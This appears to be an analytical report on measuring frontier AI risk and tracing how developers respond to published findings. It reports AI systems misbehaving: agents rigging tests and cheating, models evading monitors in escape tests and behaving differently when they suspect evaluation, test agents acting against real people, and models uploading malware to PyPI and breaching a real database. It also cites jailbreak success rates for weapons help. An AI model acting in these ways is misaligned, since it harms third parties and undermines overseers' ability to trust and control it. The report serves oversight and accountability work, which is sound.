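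Suppose borrowing equals 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £2.5 billion of capital.

The thresholds of 2 and 10 come from past banking crises. The Committee also tested other indicators on those crises. Property and share prices tended to fall back towards their trends long before a crisis, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits gave good warning of a few crises and poor warning of the rest. The Committee counted borrowing from every kind of lender, partly so that banks would have no reason to move loans to firms outside the measure.

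National authorities have to calculate and publish the formula's result, but they can set a different buffer if they explain their reasons. The Committee warned that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". The gap widens when GDP falls, for example, even if nobody has borrowed more, so a country that always followed the formula could demand extra capital in a recession. Under the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany*, the previous quarter's value stays in place if the economy has shrunk over the year.

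Other critics doubt that the credit gap suits the buffer's purpose, that it predicts crises well enough in emerging economies, or that it can be measured reliably. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of these criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Wezel, 2019) found that in a sample of EU countries the gap was not always the best guide to how much capital banks would need to cover loan losses.

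Even so, the critics are arguing about a published number with a known consequence. A bank can estimate in advance what a wider gap would cost it, and an authority that ignores the formula has to give reasons. When Anthropic raises a risk from "very low" to "low", readers have no similar way to work out what will follow.

### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known indicator for frontier AI is the time horizon, which METR defined in March 2025. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give a model the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person ten hours.

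The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2, between half-yearly reports.

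METR can measure public models without the developers' help, but it needs access to test unreleased ones. The figure is also easy to misread. A model that fails half its day-long tasks is not yet dependable enough to do an employee's job, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success.

The tasks behind the 27-hour figure have answers that METR can check, and models are better at such tasks than at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train models, and researchers can most easily build tests, on tasks where a computer can mark the answers. The time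 horizon may therefore be a poor measure of a model's ability to choose a promising line of research.

Measuring longer horizons takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added longer tasks, which keeps the chart useful but makes it harder to compare new values with old ones.

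### Dangerous abilities and safeguards

The time horizon measures general ability, but a risk report also needs to show what an attacker could do with a model. The usual methods are to compare people who have a model with people who don't, or to give the model hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. The latest official results are in the British AI Security Institute's trends report and are now more than a year old. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol as those without one.

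Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 multiplies the chance of success by less than that. If 10% of the people with only the internet had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with the model. If 50% had succeeded with only the internet, about 82% would have succeeded with the model. Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Developers and government institutes are best placed to report on such abilities because they can keep the dangerous details secure.

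How much a dangerous ability matters depends on how easily people can get at it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security start-up, measures how often an attempt to get forbidden help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. It also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. These are its results for three models released in November 2026:

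| Model | Chemical safeguards: attempts that succeed | Biological safeguards: attempts that succeed | Runs in which the agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Even a 1.4% success rate can be a serious risk, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. At 5.7% per attempt, it would be about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn as they go and a developer may ban someone who repeatedly asks about nerve agents.

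How well safeguards hold also depends on the attacker's skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, but only about a quarter of the participants had any success. An average over all attackers will therefore underestimate what the most skilled can do. Even a successful attempt is not very dangerous if the model is weak in chemistry, so a report should show safeguards and abilities side by side.

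### How often do agents misbehave?

Gray Swan's cheating rate, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, while its Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. A single figure for each company would therefore depend heavily on which models it included.

A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases a day. Most would probably be trivial, such as an agent rigging a test so that its program appears to work. Nobody knows how well the frequency of minor cheating predicts rarer and more dangerous conduct, such as sabotage.

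In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's behavior or only taught it to do well on the tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. Gray Swan can test any commercially available model, but only developers can measure how often agents misbehave while doing real work inside the company.

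### Incidents and internal use

As of early December 2026, no public body had published a total of serious AI incidents. California's first annual report may give a total for that state. The count also depends on who is asking. OpenAI allegedly reported roughly three times as many losses of control to California's investigators as it had disclosed publicly.

Outside testers also have accidents. In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests. An incident count based only on developers' reports would have missed this case.

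A report should give the number of incidents alongside the amount of activity reviewed, so that readers can calculate a rate. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorised access and said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. If those were the only cases in those runs, the rate was about two per 100,000, which another company could compare with its own. A company that starts monitoring more of its agents' activity will probably find more incidents even if the agents behave better, so it should also report what share of that activity it monitored.

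The AI Security Institute has observed that risks now appear earlier, during development, which is why measures of internal use matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures and wants embedded outside evaluators to monitor them.

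The best available overall figure comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

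A simpler figure, such as the share of code that AI writes, would be easier to check but could badly exaggerate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose programming takes 40 of every 100 hours of research, and AI makes it ten times faster. The same research then takes 64 hours, with 4 for programming and 60 for everything else. Research has become about 1.6 times faster, even though AI may be writing nearly all the code.

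### What official reports already track

Official reports cover several but not all of these indicators. The British trends report covers dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, self-replication, and the strength of safeguards, but it pools developers' results. Company scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's, name companies but mostly grade their policies and practices.

AISI also measures how well people can oversee AI. Since May 2026, its tests of unreleased models have tracked whether another AI system, acting as a monitor, could catch a model doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning,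 which leaves a monitor with less to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when researchers told recent models to escape from a weak simulated environment, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

These measurements would suit a regular report well. A model that has become harder to monitor calls for a different response from one that has become more capable but is still easy to monitor, and general ability scores do not distinguish the two.

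The International AI Safety Report relies on other people's measurements, and METR's chart is one of its key references, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. At the current rate of doubling, the time horizon on the chart grows about tenfold in a year, so an annual report that relies on the chart will soon be out of date.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about whether developers could agree on a single metric. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

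A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate its loss, researchers look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average over a long text:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and some researchers call the loss "log-perplexity". A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. Developers usually measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

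On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that all developers use the measure. OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

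Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. As with the Basel rule, everyone would know in advance the consequence of crossing a threshold.

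OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's piece did not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Kaplan compared loss with an index that combines scores from many tests of ability. These are some of the figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic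 の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model by this index. Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing their training or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

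OpenAI's own figures support the main objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) noted that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training.

But a limit that misses part of the progress could still slow it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability still rose over time, at about 52% of the overall rate. If the same held for the leading developers' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over to companies that had to look for other ways to improve.

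Another problem is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If the first divides it into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.92. If the second divides it into 180, its loss per token is 0.67, and it appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. This matters in practice because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

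Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination would give a fuller picture, but outsiders would find it harder to check. Anthropic's ability index, for example, is a modified version of a public one from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*. An auditor with access to a model could recalculate its loss on a given text much more easily than its score on such an index.

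Perplexity therefore looks more useful as one measure in a regular report than as the only limit on development. Readers can follow the trend within one company even if they cannot compare companies. Choosing a threshold for limiting development would be hard with any measure developers agreed on. The Basel Committee could test its thresholds against decades of banking crises in many countries, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

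### Why most alarms may be false

As with financial crises, even a fairly accurate indicator will mostly give false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose that 5% of quarters are dangerous. An indicator raises the alarm in 80% of the dangerous quarters, but also in 20% of the safe ones. In 1,000 quarters, it would correctly identify 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and raise 190 false alarms in the other 950. The share of alarms that are right is

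40 ÷ (40 + 190) = 17%.

The indicator is still useful. An alarm raises the estimated chance of danger from 5% to about 17%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1.3%. At 17%, an extra round of tests or an outside inspection may well be worthwhile, but a year-long halt to development would be harder to justify. The Basel formula handles uncertainty similarly, since a gap slightly above the threshold requires only a little more capital.

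Waiting for two indicators to agree would reduce false alarms. If a second indicator were equally accurate and made independent errors, both would raise the alarm in 32 dangerous quarters and 38 safe ones, so about 46% of joint alarms would be right. But requiring both would miss 18 of the 50 dangerous quarters instead of 10. AI indicators may also make the same errors, because many depend on the same few tests.

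All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for frontier AI. Even in finance, which has many past crises to study, the best evidence that gloomy central bank reports predict trouble comes mostly from the 2008 crisis.

### Gaming, and models that suspect a test

Once a number has consequences, companies have a reason to improve it without reducing the risk, for instance by training on a published test or choosing which models to report on. One possible defence, based on the Basel Committee's broad definition of borrowing, is to measure so widely that moving the risk elsewhere doesn't help. For AI, that would mean covering internal models too, and choosing some tests only after the models are finished.

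A model can also distort a test without anyone at the company intending it. If it recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real work. AISI reported that, in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the model behaved differently, but it makes a good result weaker evidence than the same result from a model that did not consider that possibility.

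The effect could create a false trend. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks it thinks are real and on 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in half the tests, the measured rate is 5.5%. If its successor is suspicious in 96% of them but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to about 1.4%. Two consecutive reports would show a large improvement, although both models cheat equally often on tasks they think are real.

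Tests can also overstate how badly a model behaves, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. Reports could state next to each result how often the model suspected a test, but this would count only the suspicions researchers can detect, and models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers could also check a random sample of the model's real work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test, and have an outside auditor draw the sample.

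## How often do AI developers respond to published findings?

AI developers rarely document a response when outsiders publish a serious finding about their models. In a count published in November 2026, 86% of such findings had no specific and proportionate response that the developer publicly linked to them. Developers may have fixed some of those problems without saying so, so the figure is a better measure of how often they report a response than of how often they act. Public scorecards have led some companies to disclose more, but there is much less evidence that scorecards have changed how companies manage severe risks.

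### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, tracks what happened after outsiders reported problems. The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard. The four collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the findings in steps:

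| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate documented response | 25 |
| Findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

The first screening excluded more than four fifths of the findings. It kept only empirical results that reflected badly on an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. A company would therefore find it hard to dismiss the remaining findings as concerns that only outsiders hold. Pooled results that name no model, like many from the British AI Security Institute, would not qualify.

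Casper and colleagues set their criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to drop awkward cases later. They then checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Suppose a university team reports that a model will explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium if asked in Welsh. If the developer writes that it retrained its filters because of the report, that counts as a response. A statement that the developer takes biological risks seriously doesn't count, because it describes no mitigation. Retraining the filters without mentioning the report doesn't count either, even though the problem may be gone. If the developer blocks only the exact question the team used, a coder could reasonably decide that the response was not proportionate.

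Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement, and other researchers might accept more responses than the coders did. But even if the coders had wrongly rejected 20 responses, 134 of the 179 findings (75%) would still have no proportionate response.

Governments did little more than developers. Casper and colleagues found some documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case. For most of the period, officials had few powers to use because the Californian and European rules had not yet taken effect. Developers therefore had little reason to worry that an adverse finding would lead to regulatory action.

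### Could companies be fixing problems without saying so?

A company may fix a problem without announcing it, because an admission could help someone who sues it and a description of the fix could help an attacker get around it. A single update may also address dozens of weaknesses, and nobody may have recorded which outside report led to which change.

Developers' publications give some support to this objection. Brundage and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. A company that doesn't name who tested its model is unlikely to report which test result led it to change something.

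The size of the problem depends on how often companies document the fixes they make:

share of findings with a documented response = share fixed × share of fixes documented.

Companies documented fixes for 25 of the 179 problems in the study, or 14%. If they documented every fix, they fixed 14% of the problems. If they documented half of their fixes, they fixed 28%, and if they documented one in five, they fixed 70%. Nobody knows what share of fixes companies document, so the study can't show whether the industry ignores most outside findings or fixes most of them without saying so.

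The 25 documented responses could also overstate the effect of published findings. A developer may try to seem responsive by crediting an outside report for a change it had already planned. It may also announce a safeguard that doesn't work well. So fewer than 14% of findings may have led to real improvements.

Other cases are harder to classify. A developer may retire a model soon after somebody finds a flaw in it, which removes the danger without any mitigation. A developer that has let people download a model can't repair the copies they already have. A finding from August 2026 had been public for only about three months when the study appeared. One repair can address several findings, so the 179 findings don't represent 179 independent decisions.

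The study also covers only findings that reached the public. Some evaluators work under agreements with an exit clause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this clause as a way for a developer to keep adverse findings unpublished, so readers may learn only that a review took place. The study could therefore overstate how often developers respond if they block the findings they least want to deal with, or understate it if they act on private warnings so quickly that nobody publishes them. Not every agreement has such a clause. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval.

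Even if developers fixed every published problem, that would not show the disclosure effect, which is the change in conduct caused by publication. To measure it, researchers would need to compare how often developers fixed published problems with how often they fixed similar unpublished problems they knew about. Casper and colleagues had no such comparison and did not present their figure as an estimate of the effect.

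Their result still matters for accountability, because after a serious finding, a customer or an official usually can't tell from the developer's publications whether the danger remains. A rival whose model has the same flaw can't learn how to fix it. European governments had to report back on the housing recommendations they received, but AI developers mostly had no such duty for the findings in this study, so their low response rate may partly reflect unreported responses.

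### Transparency scores that rose and then fell

Another way to look for a response is to score the same companies repeatedly and see whether they improve. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the third edition of a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The researchers check whether companies disclose each of 100 items of information, such as how much computing power they used to train a model and whether outsiders tested it before release.

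| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' own searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports for seven, searches for six |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that scoring changed what companies published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, and every company also in the 2023 edition disclosed something new. They did so in reports written for the Index, so the link between scoring and disclosure doesn't have to be inferred from timing. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing these reports.

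But the researchers had changed their method. In 2023 a company got credit only for what it had already made public, whereas in 2024 it could earn points by answering questions. Some answers took almost no effort. Several companies, for example, gained points by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data. A company can also disclose its energy use or who may use its model without making the model any safer.

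The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers rewrote the list of indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies can't explain the whole fall, because six companies that appeared in both editions lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators could explain some of these losses, since a company could disclose as much as before and still score lower. But Amazon lost far fewer points than Meta under the same new list, which suggests that their own choices mattered too.

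Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Its overall score in 2025 was still much higher than in 2023 (66 compared with 25).

Scoring doesn't seem to have pushed companies steadily towards openness, since those scored longest haven't improved most reliably. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places for transparency in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. IBM, which wasn't in the first edition, scored 95 in 2025, the highest mark any company has received.

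The researchers noticed that all five Frontier Model Forum members they scored ranked in the middle. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a scorecard would mostly affect companies at risk of coming last, and even that effect is uncertain, since xAI and Midjourney both received 14.

The Index may have had more influence through lawmakers. Its creators say policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act, which companies must now meet even if they ignore their scores.

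### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard deals more directly with severe risk. Its expert panel grades companies in six areas, including how they assess risks, what they commit to in their safety frameworks and whether they have a plan for controlling much more capable AI. The overall score uses the American grade-point scale, on which 4 is an A, 2 is a C and anything near 0 is an F.

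The scores below come from the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. They cover the six companies that appeared in all four.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
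| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The six companies improved over the first year and then declined slightly. The average for all companies in the Index is harder to compare over time because the set of companies changed. It fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but about 0.12 points of that drop came from adding Mistral, which scored 0.33.

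The criteria changed as well. The number of indicators grew from 33 in July 2025 to 35 in December and 37 in July 2026, when the institute added major safety incidents and military use. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so a new reviewer can move a score even if the company has changed nothing.

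Small changes in score therefore mean very little. If five reviewers grade an area and one of them raises a company from C to C+, its overall score rises by 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or 0.01. OpenAI's latest decline, from 2.31 to 2.28, is only three times as large. The institute's document shows the new score as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, which made it look as if OpenAI had dropped a grade.

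A developer's grade can also rise even though the developer has weakened a commitment that readers care about. In 2026, reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ to B−. The panel also considered the new framework's detail, risk tiers and provisions for outside review, which evidently made up for the lost promise. A reader who followed only the grade would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

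Cooperation with the scorers may explain some of the other changes. Meta did not answer the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition, but it answered the next one and rose from sixth to fourth place. xAI answered the December survey but not the next one. It fell from fourth to seventh, and its grade for information sharing dropped from C to D. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence for others. Both companies may also have changed their practices, but their scores would probably have moved somewhat even if they hadn't.

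### Which requests did companies meet?

The institute's specific requests are a better test than its averages, because readers can check whether a company did what it was asked. In July 2025, it urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December, Anthropic had promised to do so soon, and by July 2026 it had published its policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had only shared details in the survey or published related material, and xAI had not published a policy.

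Anthropic may have published its whistleblowing procedures because the Index had recommended doing so. But California had meanwhile passed SB 53, which has its own rules on whistleblowing. A company that had to revise its procedures to comply with the law could publish them with little extra work.

Companies did less in response to more demanding requests. The institute asked Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework it had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. A year later the company, by then called Z.ai, still had not published one. The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In July 2026, the panel judged that none of the industry's leaders had a credible plan.

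The earlier decision rule would predict this pattern. A bad grade causes a company some embarrassment, which may be enough to make it publish an existing document but is unlikely to make it delay a model or accept a limit that its rivals don't.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own models to find flaws, protect the models' weights from theft and report on the models' abilities and limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

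The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence, so they faced the same difficulty as Casper and colleagues. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish proof of their actions, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some of the 16 hardly develop their own models, so the promise to protect weights didn't suit them well. The low figure for security therefore doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

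Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their study can't show whether conduct improved after the promises. A company that got full marks for testing its models might have tested them anyway. The researchers recommend that future commitments require companies to report after six months on what they did, partly to clarify whether the promise made any difference.

### A stronger design from face analysis

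An earlier audit avoided much of this uncertainty by retesting the products instead of relying on what companies published. In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to 35% of darker-skinned women.

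Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the original audit? | Original audit | August 2018 |
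|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

This design is stronger than a count of public responses because the second test would have detected a silent fix. It also improves on the scorecards because the pictures and the scoring stayed the same. Amazon and Kairos, the two companies the audit had not named, give some idea of what might have happened without the publicity. Their error rates were similar to those the named companies had before the audit, but should have been low if the whole industry had been improving at the same speed.

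The first test did not include Amazon or Kairos, so the study shows that the named companies ended up with lower error rates, not that they improved more. Amazon might have started with an even higher error rate and improved a good deal. The study also covers only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. Microsoft and IBM might have released better programs even if they had not been named. Because both tests used the same pictures, a company could also have prepared its program for this particular test, if it expected a second one.

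The high error rates of Amazon's and Kairos's programs also suggest that the publicity had little effect on companies that *Gender Shades* did not name, though both could have read the paper and checked their own programs for the same fault. After OSHA's press releases, by contrast, nearby employers improved even when the releases had not named them.

The named companies had an unusually easy problem to fix. The audit gave them a single number to improve and showed which faces their programs got wrong. The usual remedy, training on more pictures of darker-skinned women, was well understood. The fix also made the products better overall, as the three programs' total error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. No company had to give up a useful ability or fall behind a rival to make it.

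Some problems found in frontier AI have a known fix. A developer that learns of a specific way around its safeguards can often block it, and outsiders can check the fix by trying the same method again. But a stricter filter may also refuse legitimate questions from biologists, which makes the product worse for some customers. Other problems have no known fix. If evaluators report that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the developer can't simply add more training examples, because training against visible signs of suspicion may only teach the model to hide them.

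## Which changes by AI developers can be traced to a published warning?

The clearest case is a search that Anthropic began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic credited the disclosure with prompting the search, which found three break-ins by Anthropic's own models. Most other changes developers made that year can be explained at least as well by something else, usually an accident the company already knew about or a result from its own tests.

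### How to trace a cause

A change can be traced to a published warning if it meets three conditions:

1. The warning came out before the company made the change.
2. The company or its staff linked the two.
3. No rival explanation fits the evidence as well.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because an accident, its publication and the threat of regulation tend to happen close together. A company whose model breaks into someone else's computers has reason to act even if the public never finds out. Publication exposes the company to readers' reactions and alerts other companies to the danger. Lawmakers may then threaten new rules, and a company may change what it does to prevent them.

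An incident report counts as a warning here if it reveals a danger that other developers may share. A change at a rival is better evidence that publication mattered than a change at the company that published the report. The company knows about most of its own accidents before it publishes anything, but its rivals usually have to read about them.

The second condition relies on the company's word, and companies have a reason to say they followed a policy rather than reacted to bad press, because it sounds more responsible.

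### A rival's disclosure and three unnoticed break-ins

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI published its disclosure on July 21, and Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases on July 23. Anthropic stopped all of these tests the same day. By July 24 it had found the three cases of unauthorised access that it made public on July 30.

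In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. The earliest incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular, which ran the test environment, knew that the tests were connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-ins would probably have gone undiscovered for longer.

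This case meets all three conditions. The order of events is clear, and Anthropic wrote on August 31 that the disclosure had "prompted" its investigation. Coincidence is unlikely. If Anthropic had already planned such a search for a random time that year, the chance of its starting within two days of the disclosure would have been about 2 in 365. Two days also left little time for a new threat of regulation to emerge.

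*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent. But OpenAI's account revealed that the attackers had come from a developer's own test, which gave other developers a reason to check their own tests. It also helped them decide where to look. The hack had happened during a test called CyberGym, so Anthropic checked its runs of CyberGym and a similar test with particular care.

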